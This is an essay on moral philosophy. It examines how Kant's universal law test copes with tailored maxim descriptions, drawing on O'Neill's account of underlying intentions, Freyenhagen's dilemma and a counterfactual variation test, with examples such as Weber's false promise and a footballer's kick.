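# Underlying intentions and fundamental maxims as what Kant's universal law test should test

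## Maxims, the universal law test and the problem of description

In the moral philosophy of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), the universal law test requires a person to act only on a principle that he or she could at the same time will as a law for everyone. Kant called the principle on which a person acts a maxim, and he held that the moral worth of an action depends on its maxim and not on what the action achieves. One of the oldest objections to the test is that the same act fits many descriptions, so a person who can choose the wording of the maxim can apparently choose the verdict too. A number of later Kantians answer that the test applies to the intention that actually guides the act, so the person cannot choose the wording.

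### What a maxim is

Kant defines "maxim" in two footnotes to *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). The first calls a maxim "the subjective principle of the volition" and contrasts it with the practical law, the principle on which every rational being would act if reason had full control over desire. The second, some twenty pages later, adds that a maxim contains a rule that reason works out under the person's own conditions, which often include ignorance and inclination. A maxim is thus the principle a person does act on, while the law is the one they ought to act on. A foolish or wicked principle is therefore still a maxim if somebody acts on it.

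Neither note gives a formula for stating a maxim. Commentators usually write it as "to do A in circumstances C for end E". The end belongs there because the same outward conduct can come from different principles. Kant illustrates this with honesty. One person keeps promises from duty and another because he worries about his credit, and the second would have no reason to be honest if lying ever became safe and profitable.

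### How the test works

Kant rephrases the requirement for his examples: act as if your maxim were to become, through your will, a universal law of nature. The person can then imagine a world in which people act on the maxim as regularly as stones fall. The procedure has four steps.

1. State the maxim: in circumstances C, I will do A for end E.
2. Turn it into a law: everyone in circumstances C does A for end E.
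3. Try to think of a world under that law in which I also act on my maxim. If the thought contradicts itself, the maxim fails by a contradiction in conception.
4. If such a world is thinkable, ask whether I can will it consistently with the other things I will as a rational being. If I cannot, the maxim fails by a contradiction in the will.

Kant's best-known case is the false promise. A man needs money, knows he will never be able to repay it, and knows nobody will lend to him unless he promises repayment. His maxim is to borrow on a promise he knows he will not keep (A), whenever he believes himself short of money (C), in order to get out of trouble (E). At the second step this becomes a law that everyone who is short of money makes such promises. At the third step the world with this law proves incoherent, because lenders would laugh at these promises as empty, and nobody could then make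 them or get money by them. The man has to suppose both that his promise will be believed and that a law holds under which nobody would believe it.

When someone borrows money on a false promise, the contradiction lies in his own plan, according to Freyenhagen (2011) in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?*, a paper on modern Kantian replies to Hegel. The borrower needs the practice of promising in order to get the money, and the universal version of his maxim would make that practice impossible. This contradiction does not depend on whether a world without promises would be a worse place, so John Stuart Mill's objection to Kant seems to fail here. Mill took the universal law test as a warning about bad consequences. Onora O'Neill (1975), in the introduction to the second edition of *Acting on Principle*, quotes his complaint that Kant finds no contradiction in the universal adoption of immoral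 rules and shows only that nobody would choose the results.

In Kant's example of refusing to help others, a man whose life is going well sees others struggling and could easily help them, but thinks, "What has it to do with me?" He will neither take anything from anyone nor give anything. Kant grants that the human race could survive with this as a universal law, and might even do better than it does now, when people talk warmly about benevolence but cheat each other whenever they can. The maxim therefore passes the third step, but it fails the fourth because the man may one day need other people's help, and by willing the law he would have deprived himself of all hope of it.

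The argument is weaker than the one about promising, because it depends on what the man wills for himself. Kant observes elsewhere in the book that many people would gladly forgo help from others if that excused them from giving any. The fourth step rules out their maxim only if Kant means that a being with needs cannot rationally renounce help, even if it says it would accept going without. For Kant, a maxim that cannot even be thought as a law violates a strict duty, such as the duty not to promise falsely, while a maxim that can be thought but not willed as a law violates a wide duty, such as the duty to help.

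### Tailored maxims

A cunning borrower, Karl Weber, might state his maxim like this: "When I, Karl Weber of Königsberg, need forty thalers on the morning of 12 May 1785, I will borrow them from Johann Hartung on a promise to repay that I know I will not keep." This is a tailored maxim, a principle worded with irrelevant detail so that it passes the test.

The second step turns it into a law for everyone: for every person x, if x is Karl Weber of Königsberg and needs forty thalers on that morning, x makes the false promise to Hartung. Only Weber meets this condition, and only once. At the third step, Weber has to imagine a world in which this law produces a single false promise. Lenders in that world have no more reason to distrust borrowers than they have now, promising goes on as before, and Weber gets his money. The maxim also passes the fourth step, because the law does not stop Weber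 from relying on other people's promises for the rest of his life, as he may want to.

The second step fails, even though Weber performs it exactly and "everyone" still covers everyone. Universalising was meant to replace one man's act with a general practice, to see whether the act would still be possible. But when the circumstances C hold of only one man on one morning, the world under the law is simply the world in which Weber lies to Hartung. The third and fourth steps are still sound, but there is no general practice for them to test.

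If everyone knew this law, as everyone in Kant's example seems to know that borrowers lie, Hartung would know that it applied to Weber and refuse him, and the contradiction would return. Weber can avoid this by replacing the names with facts that Hartung cannot check, such as what Weber dreamt the night before and how many coins he has sewn into his coat. Hartung might then know the law without knowing that it applies to Weber. Since it applies to extremely few men, he would lend.

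Kant's account of wrongdoing explains why this feels like a cheat. He says that people who break a duty do not really will that their maxim become a law. They will that the opposite remain the law, but allow themselves an exception. Weber has written his exception into the wording of the law, so the test can no longer detect it as an exception.

An agent can tailor a maxim by thinning the description of the act as well as by narrowing the circumstances. Freyenhagen imagines a footballer, whom he calls Eric Cantona, walking off the pitch in anger when an opposing fan insults him. The player's maxim is that whenever he, the French number 7 of Manchester United, is insulted by this particular fan in this stadium on 25 January 1995, he will kick "the amassed matter at space x". The club, shirt number and date narrow the circumstances, as Weber's names do. The quoted phrase describes the act so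 thinly that it leaves out the injured person, and with him anything that might have made the maxim hard to will.

The way a maxim is described can also make an acceptable act fail the test. Under the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the American South, black passengers could not sit in the front seats of many buses, and Rosa Parks became famous in the 1950s for defying segregation on a bus. Freyenhagen points out that if her maxim was always to sit at the front, it fails at the third step, because a bus doesn't have enough front seats for everyone. Bagnoli (2021), in *The Practical Significance of Kant’s Categorical Imperative*, sorts the known counterexamples into false positives, which are wrong acts that pass, and false negatives, which are acceptable acts that fail. False positives count against the claim that passing the test is sufficient for an act to be right,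 and false negatives count against the claim that passing is necessary.

### Anscombe's objection and Hegel's

The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe turned this into a general objection in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958). She remarks that Kant felt so strongly about lying that he never considered that someone might relevantly describe a lie as anything other than just a lie, for example as "a lie in such-and-such circumstances". She concludes that his rule about maxims is "useless without stipulations" about which descriptions of an act may go into a maxim.

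Anscombe's point is about actions in general, and she makes it against Mill as well. He never considered that acts of murder and theft can be described in other ways, and nearly any act that falls under one principle of utility can be described so that it falls under several. The same paper gives some reason to doubt that a neat formula could supply the missing stipulation. In Anscombe's example, the plain fact that a grocer had potatoes carted to a customer's house supports the richer description that he supplied the customer with potatoes, and further facts make it true that the customer owes him money. The plain facts are enough for the richer description in normal circumstances, but exceptional circumstances can always upset the inference, and she thinks that no theory can list them in advance.

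Hegel had pressed a related point a century and a half earlier, making two distinct objections to Kant's example of a man who holds a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. One, in *On the Scientific Ways of Treating Natural Law* (1802–03), concerns Kant's claim that if everyone denied unrecorded deposits, nobody would make deposits any more. Hegel asks what contradiction there is in that. He argues that the test can establish the tautology that if there is property then it is property, but not that there ought to be any property. Kantians have a decent answer, the same one they gave to Mill. As Freyenhagen explains on their behalf, the man who keeps the deposit got hold of it through the practice of depositing, so his maxim depends on a practice that it would destroy as a universal law. Kantians therefore don't first have to prove that the practice is good.

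That answer does not meet the second attack. In a passage of the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) that Freyenhagen quotes, Hegel has the man stop regarding the money as someone else's and start regarding it as his own. Keeping what one regards as one's own is perfectly consistent. "Alteration of the point of view is not contradiction", Hegel writes, and he compares the change to giving a present, when the giver goes from seeing a thing as his to seeing it as another's without contradicting himself. The comparison is poor because an owner has the power to give a thing away, while the holder of a deposit has no power to make it his. But this objection relies on the rules of property, and the man's new maxim is to keep what is mine. He reaches it by changing one noun, without adding any names or dates, and it no longer mentions a deposit to which those rules could apply.

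Freyenhagen also offers the Kantian a reply to this. A man who deliberately redescribes things is acting on a further maxim, roughly to redescribe whatever he likes whenever it benefits him, and that maxim may well fail the test. This reply does not cover a man who has talked himself into believing that the money is his.

### The dilemma about limits on descriptions

Kantians therefore seem to need a limit on how maxims can be described, but Freyenhagen presents this as a dilemma. Without a limit, any maxim can pass if it is worded suitably, so the test is empty. But a limit adds a substantive rule from outside Kant's principle about what to mention, so the principle is no longer purely formal.

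If that rule is a moral one, the argument is circular. Suppose Weber must mention the lie and leave out the date because deceiving Hartung matters morally and the date does not. Then someone has already decided that deception matters before Weber reaches the first step of the test, which was supposed to show him that. A Kantian will naturally try to repair the Rosa Parks case by saying that her maxim was really to oppose unjust institutions by permissible means, but this repair has the same defect. Although that maxim passes, applying the words "unjust" and "permissible" already requires moral judgments, and she cannot tell from the maxim whether sitting at the front of the bus is one of the permissible means.

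Barbara Herman, another Kantian, accepts a good part of this. She holds that people need "rules of moral salience", acquired in their moral education, to pick out the features of a situation that call for moral thought before they can frame a maxim worth testing. Freyenhagen asks what the test is still for if a well-disposed person has already described the case correctly. It might help when two salient features conflict, or curb people's habit of excusing themselves. Those are real uses, but Kant claimed more. He thought ordinary people with this one principle as their compass could tell good from evil in every case that came up, without learning anything new.

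A ban on proper names and dates would be a purely logical limit and so avoid the circle, but it would not stop a maxim from singling out one person. Weber's dream and his hidden coins are general features that any number of people could share, yet a long enough list of such features will identify him as surely as his name does. The ban also does not affect the case of Hegel's man, since "keep what is mine" contains neither a name nor a date.

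The remaining limit on the description comes from the agent. Kant's second footnote suggests that, contrary to the dilemma, the choice of description was never open, because a maxim is the principle on which the person acts. Which principle Weber acted on is a question of fact, and he can be wrong or lie about it. According to Freyenhagen, the most widely accepted Kantian view is that the maxim to test is the one the agent sincerely believes he is acting on, and this adds no moral premise, because it is part of the idea of testing one's own maxim. Weber went to Hartung because he wanted money and thought a promise would get it, not because of the date. In O'Neill's version of the proposal, the test applies to the underlying intention, the one that guides and controls a person's more specific intentions.

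## O'Neill's account of the underlying intention

O'Neill worked on this answer for nearly forty years and changed it. In *Acting on Principle* (1975), the description that counts is the one in the agent's own intention. In *Consistency in Action* (1985), it is the one in the intention that guides the agent's other intentions. When she reprinted the essay in 1989, she added a note saying she would no longer use the word "intention" in this way, and in 2013 she looked back on the project in a new introduction to *Acting on Principle*. The changes look small, but they affect what the test permits Karl Weber to do.

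### From the agent's intention to the underlying one

Anscombe tutored O'Neill at Oxford in the early 1960s, and O'Neill knew of her objection before beginning to work on Kant. O'Neill says in the 2013 introduction that she turned to Kant after losing faith in the theory of rational choice, which she had studied at Harvard in a seminar run by the philosopher Robert Nozick. That theory starts from a list of an agent's options. Listing the options requires describing them, and each option fits many descriptions, so O'Neill thought the theory had the same problem that Anscombe had found in Kant and Mill. This suggests that people who reason about what to do will not get rid of the problem by changing their moral theory, though it does not defend Kant.

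In the third chapter of her 1975 book, "A solution to the problem of relevant descriptions", O'Neill answers Anscombe's demand for a stipulation by letting the agent supply the description. A later critical paper, *On the Expressive Limits of Kant's Universalizability Tests*, says that she gave maxims the form "I will A if B", where A is the act and B the condition for doing it. To test the maxim, one forms its "universalized typified counterpart", which is "everyone will A if B". The word "will" expressed a decision in the maxim, but in the counterpart it expresses a regularity, as when people say that a dropped stone will fall. Whatever the agent put in the places of A and B stays the same in the counterpart.

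This deals with the footballer who describes his kick as aimed at some amassed matter. He saw a man in front of him and meant to kick him. Weber's case is harder, because he did intend to get forty thalers, to get them from Hartung, and to do it that morning. A full statement of his intention would include these details. So if the maxim may contain anything the agent intended, it can again include names and dates.

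O'Neill's 1980 essay on famine, reprinted in shortened form in an anthology as *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief* (2004), offers a partial remedy. In it, O'Neill defines a maxim as a person's policy or, if the person has no settled policy, "the principle underlying the particular intention or decision". Someone who decides to give ten per cent of this year's income to famine relief has as a maxim the principle of tithing for famine relief. This principle omits the year but still includes the percentage and the cause.

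*Consistency in Action* gives a general reason for leaving such details out. In a passage quoted by Baron in *Moral Worth and Moral Rightness, Maxims and Actions*, O'Neill applies the test to the underlying intention, "the intention that guides and controls other more specific intentions". An agent has many intentions in doing a single act, and some depend on others. Weber's intention to go to Hartung depended on his intention to get money by a false promise, and he would have tried somebody else if Hartung had been away. The maxim therefore leaves out Hartung's name, even though it is part of what Weber intended. It also leaves out the dream and the coins in the coat, because they did not guide what he did.

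Baron agrees with O'Neill that the test applies to the agent's maxim, and questions only her further claim that it separates acts with moral worth from acts without it. She also reports the 1989 note and, out of respect for it, writes "maxim" or "practical principle" where O'Neill had written "intention". The change has some point, because the second step of Kant's test needs something that many people can adopt, at different times and in acts that look quite different. A principle can be shared in this way, but an intention, in the ordinary sense, is a state of one person's mind, so nobody else can have Weber's. The word "intention" also encourages readers to look for a conscious episode just before the act. This worry fits a general argument in *Constructions of Reason*, the collection in which the note appeared, where O'Neill (1989) traces the charge that Kant's ethics is incoherent to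 the habit of reading modern conceptions of rationality, action and rights into it.

The note changes the name of what is tested from "intention" to "principle", but what guides Weber is the same under either name. The older name is convenient because it keeps the contrast with specific intentions in view, which is easy to lose. In a chapter summary for students, Oxford University Press explains O'Neill's "intention" as roughly equivalent to Kant's "maxim". That fits her simpler account of the end-in-itself formula, but it would make the 1985 essay incoherent if it also covered specific intentions.

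Looking back in 2013, O'Neill says that Anscombe's work on descriptions influenced her deeply, though she doubted Anscombe's conclusions. She too thought that principles guide action "by shaping or forming it", as formal rather than efficient causes. In Aristotle's terms, the efficient cause of a house is the builder at work, and its formal cause is the design. On this view the underlying intention is the design that makes the specific intentions parts of a single act, rather than something that comes first and sets them off one after another. O'Neill adds that she would no longer take "quite so austere and formal" an approach to the structure of maxims, although she still sees its advantages. None of this changes the test, but it corrects the mechanical picture that the words "guides and controls" may suggest. O'Neill returns to the problem in *From Principles to Practice*, where she again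 begins with Anscombe and relevant descriptions.

### Making a visitor welcome

In the 1985 essay, O'Neill gives the example of a host who makes a new visitor welcome by offering coffee. The host has many specific intentions in doing so, such as to use a certain mug and to add milk. If there had been no coffee, she could have made the visitor welcome in some other way. The offer of coffee is therefore subordinate to the maxim of making the visitor welcome.

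We can test the example by changing one detail at a time and asking what the host would then have done. If the mug were dirty, she would take another. If the visitor disliked coffee, she would make tea, and if the power failed, she might bring out some biscuits and sit down to talk. In each case a specific intention changes, but she still makes the visitor welcome. If she wanted the visitor gone, she would have no reason to fetch the mug and milk, or to look for a substitute when the coffee ran out. Her specific intentions therefore depend on her intention to make the visitor welcome, which does not depend on any one of them. Nor do the specific intentions reveal the underlying one by themselves, since in a place where an offer of coffee was an insult, a host could use the same mug and milk to make a visitor unwelcome.

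Mandle (2023), in *Maxims*, argues that this reasoning closely resembles the way people pick out a cause. Kant has an example of a ship that the current drives downstream. The ship would have moved the same way if it had been red or had carried one more sailor, so neither the paint nor the size of the crew explains the movement. Mandle takes maxims to be causal laws that explain a person's actions, except that each law holds only for the person responsible for it. On this view, the colour of the mug does not explain the host's action, just as the colour of the ship does not explain its movement. The comparison also helps explain exceptions. A dropped anchor would have stopped the ship without proving that the current had no force, and a host who offers nothing because a pan has caught fire has not given up her maxim. Mandle's language is more causal than O'Neill's talk of design, but both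 accounts focus on what the act depended on rather than on its fullest description.

The example also bears on the old complaint that Kant's ethics ignores circumstances. O'Neill points out in the 2013 introduction that critics often combine this complaint with the charge that his ethics is empty, although the two are incompatible because a principle that prescribes nothing cannot prescribe rigidly. A host who acts on a principle of welcome will not press coffee on a guest who hates it. She can keep the same principle with very different guests because she adapts her specific intentions to them.

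The host's wish to make the visitor welcome may itself depend on something else, such as a hope that the visitor will lend her money, and O'Neill's formula does not specify how far up this chain to go.

### Maxims, specific intentions and plans

In *O'Neill and Kant on Rational Willing*, Banham (2012) goes through the 1985 essay step by step, calling the maxim an aim and the specific intention a policy. These terms are confusing beside the famine essay, where a maxim expresses a policy. He clarifies the distinction in reply to a reader who thought that a maxim of deception was specific and asked what the aim and the policy would be. Banham answers that the policy concerns the given person in the given situation, while the aim is to achieve a certain end by a certain means that the agent takes to be permissible. The underlying intention therefore includes the means as well as the end. Weber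 and an honest borrower share the end of getting money, so a test applied to that end alone would miss Weber's lie.

A maxim is a principle by which an agent governs herself, so it would be just as wrong to treat any sufficiently general description of what she did as her maxim. The host who pours coffee is also moving a warm liquid from one vessel to another, but that description did not guide her act. The critical paper on O'Neill's 1975 account also makes this point about logic. If a woman helps a friend move house, it follows that she has helped a friend, but not that she acted on a principle of helping friends. She may have no such principle, or she may have one with an exception and be willing to help her friends with anything except moving.

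How long an intention lasts does not determine whether it is the underlying one, though people often take the more general intention to be the longer-lasting one. The host in the visitor example may have no plan to receive visitors and may never receive another, yet on this one afternoon her intention to make the visitor welcome controls everything else she does. The famine essay allows for such cases when it says that a person without a settled policy still acts on some principle. A plan can also run for years and remain specific. Suppose the host decides to give a dinner on the first Friday of every month for the next ten years, so that her new neighbours will feel at home. She would drop this plan tomorrow if she learned that the neighbours dreaded dinners, because the dinners, like the coffee, are only a way of carrying out the maxim of making people welcome.

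A maxim can also guide an act without the agent thinking of it. A practised host may fill the kettle while talking about the weather, without thinking about making her guest welcome. Banham goes further and says that agents may be unable to state their maxim even when asked, since they need not have had the general aim in mind when they acted. An observer has to infer the maxim by connecting several acts and asking what would make sense of them together. Making coffee for one guest is consistent with many maxims, but also making tea for another and giving a third a lift to the station begins to narrow them down.

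### The principles of rational intending

If the underlying intention controls the specific ones, they must be able to fit it or fail to fit it. Kant states one requirement for this fit, the hypothetical imperative: whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, so far as reason governs his actions. He thinks this is analytically true, since a person who refuses to take the only available means to something merely wishes for it. O'Neill restates the requirement as one about intentions and, in Banham's account of the essay, adds five more. The example of the visitor can illustrate each of them.

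1. An agent must intend some means that are sufficient for the end, as well as those that are indispensable. Opening the door is indispensable to making a visitor welcome, but a host who opens it and walks away has intended too little.
2. If such means are not available, the agent must seek them. With an empty cupboard, the host has to go to the shop or think of something else.
3. The agent must also intend the necessary and sufficient components of the end. A friendly greeting does not produce a welcome at some later moment, because it is already part of one.
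4. The specific intentions must be consistent with one another. The host cannot give the only spare bed to this visitor and also to his brother, who wants a bed to himself.
5. The foreseeable results of the specific intentions must not conflict with the underlying intention. A host who serves walnut cake to a visitor she knows to be allergic to nuts is not making him welcome, whatever she feels about him.

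Banham notes that the list is probably incomplete. It contains no moral principles, and someone who competently planned and carried out a poisoning would follow every item on it. This helps O'Neill, because including a moral principle here would bring back the circularity that Kantians were trying to avoid.

O'Neill needs the list because she refuses to appeal to what people want. *Consistency in Action* opens by contrasting Kant's test with tests that depend on desires, among them the Golden Rule and the proposals of the twentieth-century philosophers R. M. Hare and Marcus Singer. Under such tests, O'Neill argues, a change in human desires could make any type of act morally acceptable. Kant's principle does not mention wants. It concerns what a person *can* will, so a maxim has to fail through some inconsistency and not because anybody dislikes the result.

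O'Neill distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency. Conceptual inconsistency, her name for the contradiction in conception, lies within the maxim itself. A maxim can have this fault without being universalised if it aims at two things that exclude each other, as when someone resolves to live as a hermit and be the life of every party. More often the fault appears only when the maxim is universalised. A maxim of deception, for example, is coherent as one person's principle, which is why deceivers succeed. Volitional inconsistency, her name for the contradiction in the will, lies between the underlying intention and the specific intentions that go with it, or among those specific intentions. The principles of rational intending apply to this second kind.

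### Refusing help

Kant's prosperous man has the maxim of never helping anyone. He can hold it consistently as a private principle, since he can refuse help to others and still accept it from them. But if the maxim were a law for everyone, it would conflict with the intentions he must form as a rational agent with purposes of his own.

Suppose a man whose underlying intention is to help no one is putting a roof on his house before winter. His powers are limited, so he cannot be sure of finishing alone, and one day he breaks a leg and needs a neighbour's help. If he still wills to have the roof, the hypothetical imperative requires a specific intention to get that help. But if he wills his maxim as a universal law, he wills that nobody help anyone, including the neighbour who could help him. His underlying intention, in its universal form, therefore rules out a specific intention that his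 own project requires. Other people's conduct matters to the argument because Kant's principle, as O'Neill reads it, concerns many agents who affect one another, and none of them may make an exception of himself.

The hypothetical imperative is not quite enough for this argument. Kant restricts it to means within the agent's power, and in a world without helpers, nobody has the power to get help. The man might therefore say that reason no longer requires him to intend it. But the second principle on O'Neill's list still requires him to seek the means he lacks to what he wills, and willing a law that takes them away is hardly a way of seeking them. Banham reports that O'Neill also uses a further principle for Kant's example of the man who lets his talents rust, whose maxim violates the requirement to intend sufficient means as well as the hypothetical imperative.

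This argument is stronger than the one in Kant's text, because it depends on what the man is committed to by having ends at all, not on whether he would like to be helped. He can escape it only by dropping any end as soon as it turns out to need somebody's help. The principles of rational intending permit that, since they require a person to take the means *or* give up the end. But few human beings could do it, because they would have to be ready to drop even the end of staying alive. So the argument relies on the fact that the agents have limited powers and some purposes they will not abandon. That seems reasonable, and this fact is much steadier than a preference, but it goes beyond logical consistency.

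Proving a duty to help also takes more than showing that the maxim fails. In *Acting on Principle*, O'Neill took the further step by testing each maxim together with its contrary. If one passes and the other fails, the agent has a duty to act on the one that passes. If both pass, as "to buy clockwork trains" and "never to buy clockwork trains" do, acting on either is permitted but not required. She gives the same verdict if both fail, because some maxims that not everyone could follow seem harmless, such as buying clockwork trains but never selling them.

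*On the Expressive Limits of Kant's Universalizability Tests* derives a contradiction from this procedure. The maxim never to help anyone fails the test, while a contrary maxim, helping nonwhites not to be killed by white supremacists, passes, so refusing all help is forbidden. But helping white supremacists to kill nonwhites is also a contrary, and it fails too, which makes refusing all help merely permissible. The most promising of the paper's several repairs is to require that every contrary of a maxim fail before the maxim becomes a duty, but a maxim has infinitely many contraries and nobody could test them all. This does real damage to the procedure of 1975 and illustrates a problem that the austere treatment of maxims can cause. It does not affect the contradiction in the will, since the man with the broken leg still cannot will his own maxim as a law.

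### The principle on which one "sees oneself as acting"

The famine essay also defines a maxim as "the principle on which one sees oneself as acting". This definition is hard to reconcile with the idea that the principle need not be conscious. If the host never thinks about welcoming anybody, it is unclear in what sense she sees herself as acting on a maxim of welcome.

The essay suggests an answer when it says that people who act intentionally have at least one maxim and can state it if they reflect. "Sees" would then mean something like "would recognise". The host who fills the kettle out of habit will say, when asked, that she was making her visitor feel at home, without having to work it out from evidence. This reading covers cases of habit and inattention, which probably account for most unconscious maxims.

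Reflection may not reveal a person's underlying intention, because she may be deceiving herself. A host might sincerely believe that she welcomes people for their own sake, yet be attentive to visitors with money to invest and have a headache whenever the others call. On reflection she would state a maxim of welcome, but she would be wrong about what guides her. O'Neill's essay describes a similar case, in which a couple use no contraception and do not abstain from sex, but insist that they never meant to have more children. She says that unless they are amazingly ignorant, people will infer that their words do not express their true intentions. She adds that the test applies to the intention on which someone acts and not to "some prettified version that one may avow". But the couple may believe the prettified version themselves, in which case it is the principle on which they see themselves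 as acting.

The two definitions therefore pick out different principles in exactly the cases where people have a motive to get the description wrong. The "guides and controls" definition is the better one. It also fits Kant better, since he held, as Mandle emphasises, that people never directly observe even their own maxims. The other definition can still limit the vocabulary of maxims. A maxim has to be in terms that the agent possesses and uses, because a description that means nothing to her could not have shaped what she did. A host who unknowingly passes on influenza has no maxim of infecting visitors, however regularly she does it. The agent's point of view thus still determines which descriptions could be her maxim, but which of them is her maxim depends on what guided her.

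The choice matters for Hegel's man with the deposit, who has talked himself into believing that the money is his. If his maxim is the principle he sees himself as acting on, it is to keep what is his own, and it passes the test. If it is the principle that guided him, we have to ask how he came to believe the money was his. Suppose he would never have reconsidered who owned a deposit of worthless paper, and would have found another argument if this one had failed. Then he had settled on his conclusion before he began reasoning, and a principle of keeping valuable things that other people have left with him controlled both his conduct and his change of view. Kant said that this maxim would put an end to deposits.

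## At what level the underlying intention lies

The host in O'Neill's example offers coffee to make her visitor welcome. Suppose she wants him to feel welcome so that he will lend her money, wants the money to pay off a debt on her house, and wants to keep the house because she would be miserable anywhere else. Each of these aims guides and controls the one below it, so O'Neill's definition of the underlying intention fits all of them and excludes only the offer of coffee.

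The level of generality at which an intention is described can change the verdict. Weber's underlying intentions become steadily more general, from getting forty thalers out of Hartung on a certain morning, to getting money by a false promise, to getting money by any safe means, and finally to getting whatever he wants. The principle about Hartung passes the universal law test, and the principle about false promises fails it. The most general principle is so vague that it is hard to say what world one should imagine when testing it. Kantians therefore need a way to exclude details such as names and dates, and a reason to stop generalizing at a particular level.

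### The variation test

Freyenhagen's footballer claims to act on a maxim that mentions his nationality, his shirt number, the date and the place where the fan sits. Freyenhagen argues that if the footballer really acted on this maxim, he would have to give up his intention if any of these details turned out to be false. He would have had to leave the fan alone if he had discovered that he was not French, that the fan was in a different seat, or that he had the date wrong. But he would have kicked the fan anyway, and would have admitted this if pressed, so the maxim he recites is not the one he acts on.

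This reasoning gives a general procedure, the variation test. For each detail in the description of the act, we ask whether the agent would still have acted if he had believed something different about that detail and everything else had been the same. If he would have, the detail drops out of the principle. The table applies the test to Freyenhagen's three details and to the insult, which he does not vary.

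| Detail | Change | What the footballer does | Part of his principle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | He learns that he is not French | Kicks the fan | No |
| Date | He learns that it is 26 January | Kicks the fan | No |
| Seat | The fan is one seat further along | Kicks the fan | No |
| Insult | The fan says nothing to him | Walks on to the changing room | Yes |

The remaining principle is roughly "when someone insults me, I will kick him". It includes the injured person because the footballer would not have kicked a sack of sand in the same place, a reason that does not depend on arguing that injuries matter morally. Every step concerns what the footballer would have done, so the procedure avoids the circularity in Freyenhagen's dilemma.

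We should vary what the agent believes, since a fact he knows nothing about cannot guide him. If the footballer had misheard a fan who was really shouting at the referee, he would have kicked just the same, although insults matter to his principle. A sprained ankle or a fan in the upper tier would have stopped the kick without revealing anything about the principle. In such cases we have to ask whether he would have given the matter up or looked for another way to hit back. If he would have waited for the fan at the gate, then the kick is related to his principle as the coffee is to the host's, and his principle is the more general one of hurting people who insult him.

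The variation test also helps with acceptable acts that seem to fail. Freyenhagen points out that someone could sincerely hold the maxim of always sitting at the front of the bus, which fails the universal law test. If a passenger who likes the view would sit further back when the front is full, her principle is to take a front seat when one is free, and everybody can act on that. A passenger defying segregation would sit at the back if the law kept black passengers out of the back. Her principle is to refuse to let the bus company seat her by race. This principle doesn't contain the words "unjust" or "permissible", which made the earlier repair of the Rosa Parks case circular, and her plan doesn't depend on segregated seating surviving.

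### When the narrow principle is the real one

According to Freyenhagen, Kantians place three limits on a maxim before they test it. The agent must sincerely hold it, it must be instrumentally rational, and it must concern a type of action, such as deception for personal gain, and leave out details like the time of day. But an agent might sincerely hold a tailored maxim.

Suppose an astrologer has told the footballer that he can strike a man without harm to himself only on 25 January. The date then affects what he does, because on the 26th he would have walked on. But if the astrologer had named the 26th, he would have waited a day. The date mattered to him only because of the advice, and his principle is to hurt people who insult him when he believes he will get away with it. Most odd details are likewise not part of the principle, since people who care about a date, for example, usually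 have a reason that could have applied to another date.

Someone who cares about the date for no further reason is a harder case. Petersen (2009), in *Kant à la Davidson*, takes up the German philosopher Rüdiger Bittner's argument that a maxim is a principle of willing, and that a principle is a kind of rule. Petersen explains this by comparing maxims with laws. A law that everyone always lies generalises over both persons and situations. A maxim holds for only one person, so it doesn't generalise over persons, but to be a principle it must still generalise over situations. "I will lie now" is therefore not a maxim, while "I always lie in situations of this kind" could be one.

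This excludes a decision to kick this man now. It does not exclude the footballer's recited maxim, which begins with "whenever" and covers every situation of a certain kind, even though only one such situation happens to occur. Requiring a kind of situation that can recur would not exclude Weber's dream or his hidden coins, since these can recur too. Freyenhagen concludes that the kick would be wrong even if the player sincerely held his maxim in all its detail and had not adopted it to deceive anyone, and the universal law test would miss this.

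A Kantian might reply that a man who would attack only on one date has a compulsion, not a principle. That may be right about him, but prejudice has the same structure and is common. A man might readily help his neighbours but refuse to help members of one small immigrant group. If we change the day or the kind of help they need, he still refuses, but if we change the person's origin, he helps. The narrow detail survives the variation test because it guides his choice. If his maxim were a law for everyone, nobody would help members of that group, but he does not belong to it and could still get help when he needed it. The contradiction that condemned the man who helps no one therefore does not arise.

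Sometimes a wider principle lies behind the prejudice. The man may refuse these people because he helps only those who can do something for him in return, and then their origin, like the date, isn't part of his principle. But there may be no wider principle. The variation test prevents people from choosing a narrow description to get the verdict they want, but it can't prevent them from having narrow principles. I think this is its most serious limit, because real wrongdoers often sincerely treat other people as exceptions.

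### When two principles predict the same conduct

In the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a merchant who keeps one fixed price for everyone, so that a child pays the same as anybody else. Mandle gives three reasons the merchant might do this: fondness for his customers, which Kant thinks implausible here, concern for his reputation, and a principle of honesty. Since the conduct is the same in each case, Mandle infers that a maxim must include both the end and what Kant calls the incentive, which is whatever the agent takes to be good about the act or the end.

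The variation test can often separate these merchants. Suppose a customer knows no prices, has no friends in town and will never return. The merchant who cares only about his reputation has no reason to treat this customer fairly, but the honest one still does. Kant reasons similarly about staying alive. Most people preserve their lives because they want to live, so he imagines a man who preserves his life even though grief has taken away all his taste for it. Since this man has no inclination to live, only duty can explain what he does.

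But that reasoning supports a conclusion only about the man after his loss. In happier years he may have looked after himself purely because he enjoyed living, and would have done so from duty only if that enjoyment had gone. A merchant can likewise be fair today for the sake of his reputation and also have a principle of honesty that he would act on if his reputation ceased to matter. Because he would still charge the traveller the fair price, the variation test removes reputation from his maxim, even though he acted for the sake of his reputation. The same problem arises with causes. If one guard rings the alarm while a second stands ready to ring it, the alarm would have sounded without the first guard, yet he is the one who rang it. What an agent would have done is therefore good evidence of what guided him, but it is not conclusive when he has a backup principle.

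Two principles might also agree in every circumstance, so that varying the circumstances could not distinguish them. They should then get the same verdict from the test for contradiction in conception, though one may still deserve more moral credit than the other. Suppose one failed the test and the other passed. In a world where everyone acted on the first, a rational agent who held it would give up the act, because it would no longer serve his end, while an agent who held the second could continue. The two principles would therefore lead to different conduct in that world, so they would not agree in every circumstance.

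### How far up the chain goes

According to Mandle, Kant thinks that when a causal law holds only under certain conditions, reason leads people to explain it by looking for a more comprehensive law without those conditions, and ultimately for a single fundamental power behind all the particular ones. Kant treats this power as a goal of inquiry that people may never reach. Mandle finds the same pattern in maxims. The footballer kicks people who insult him because he has a more general maxim of hurting people who insult him, and he may have that maxim because he cannot bear to lose face.

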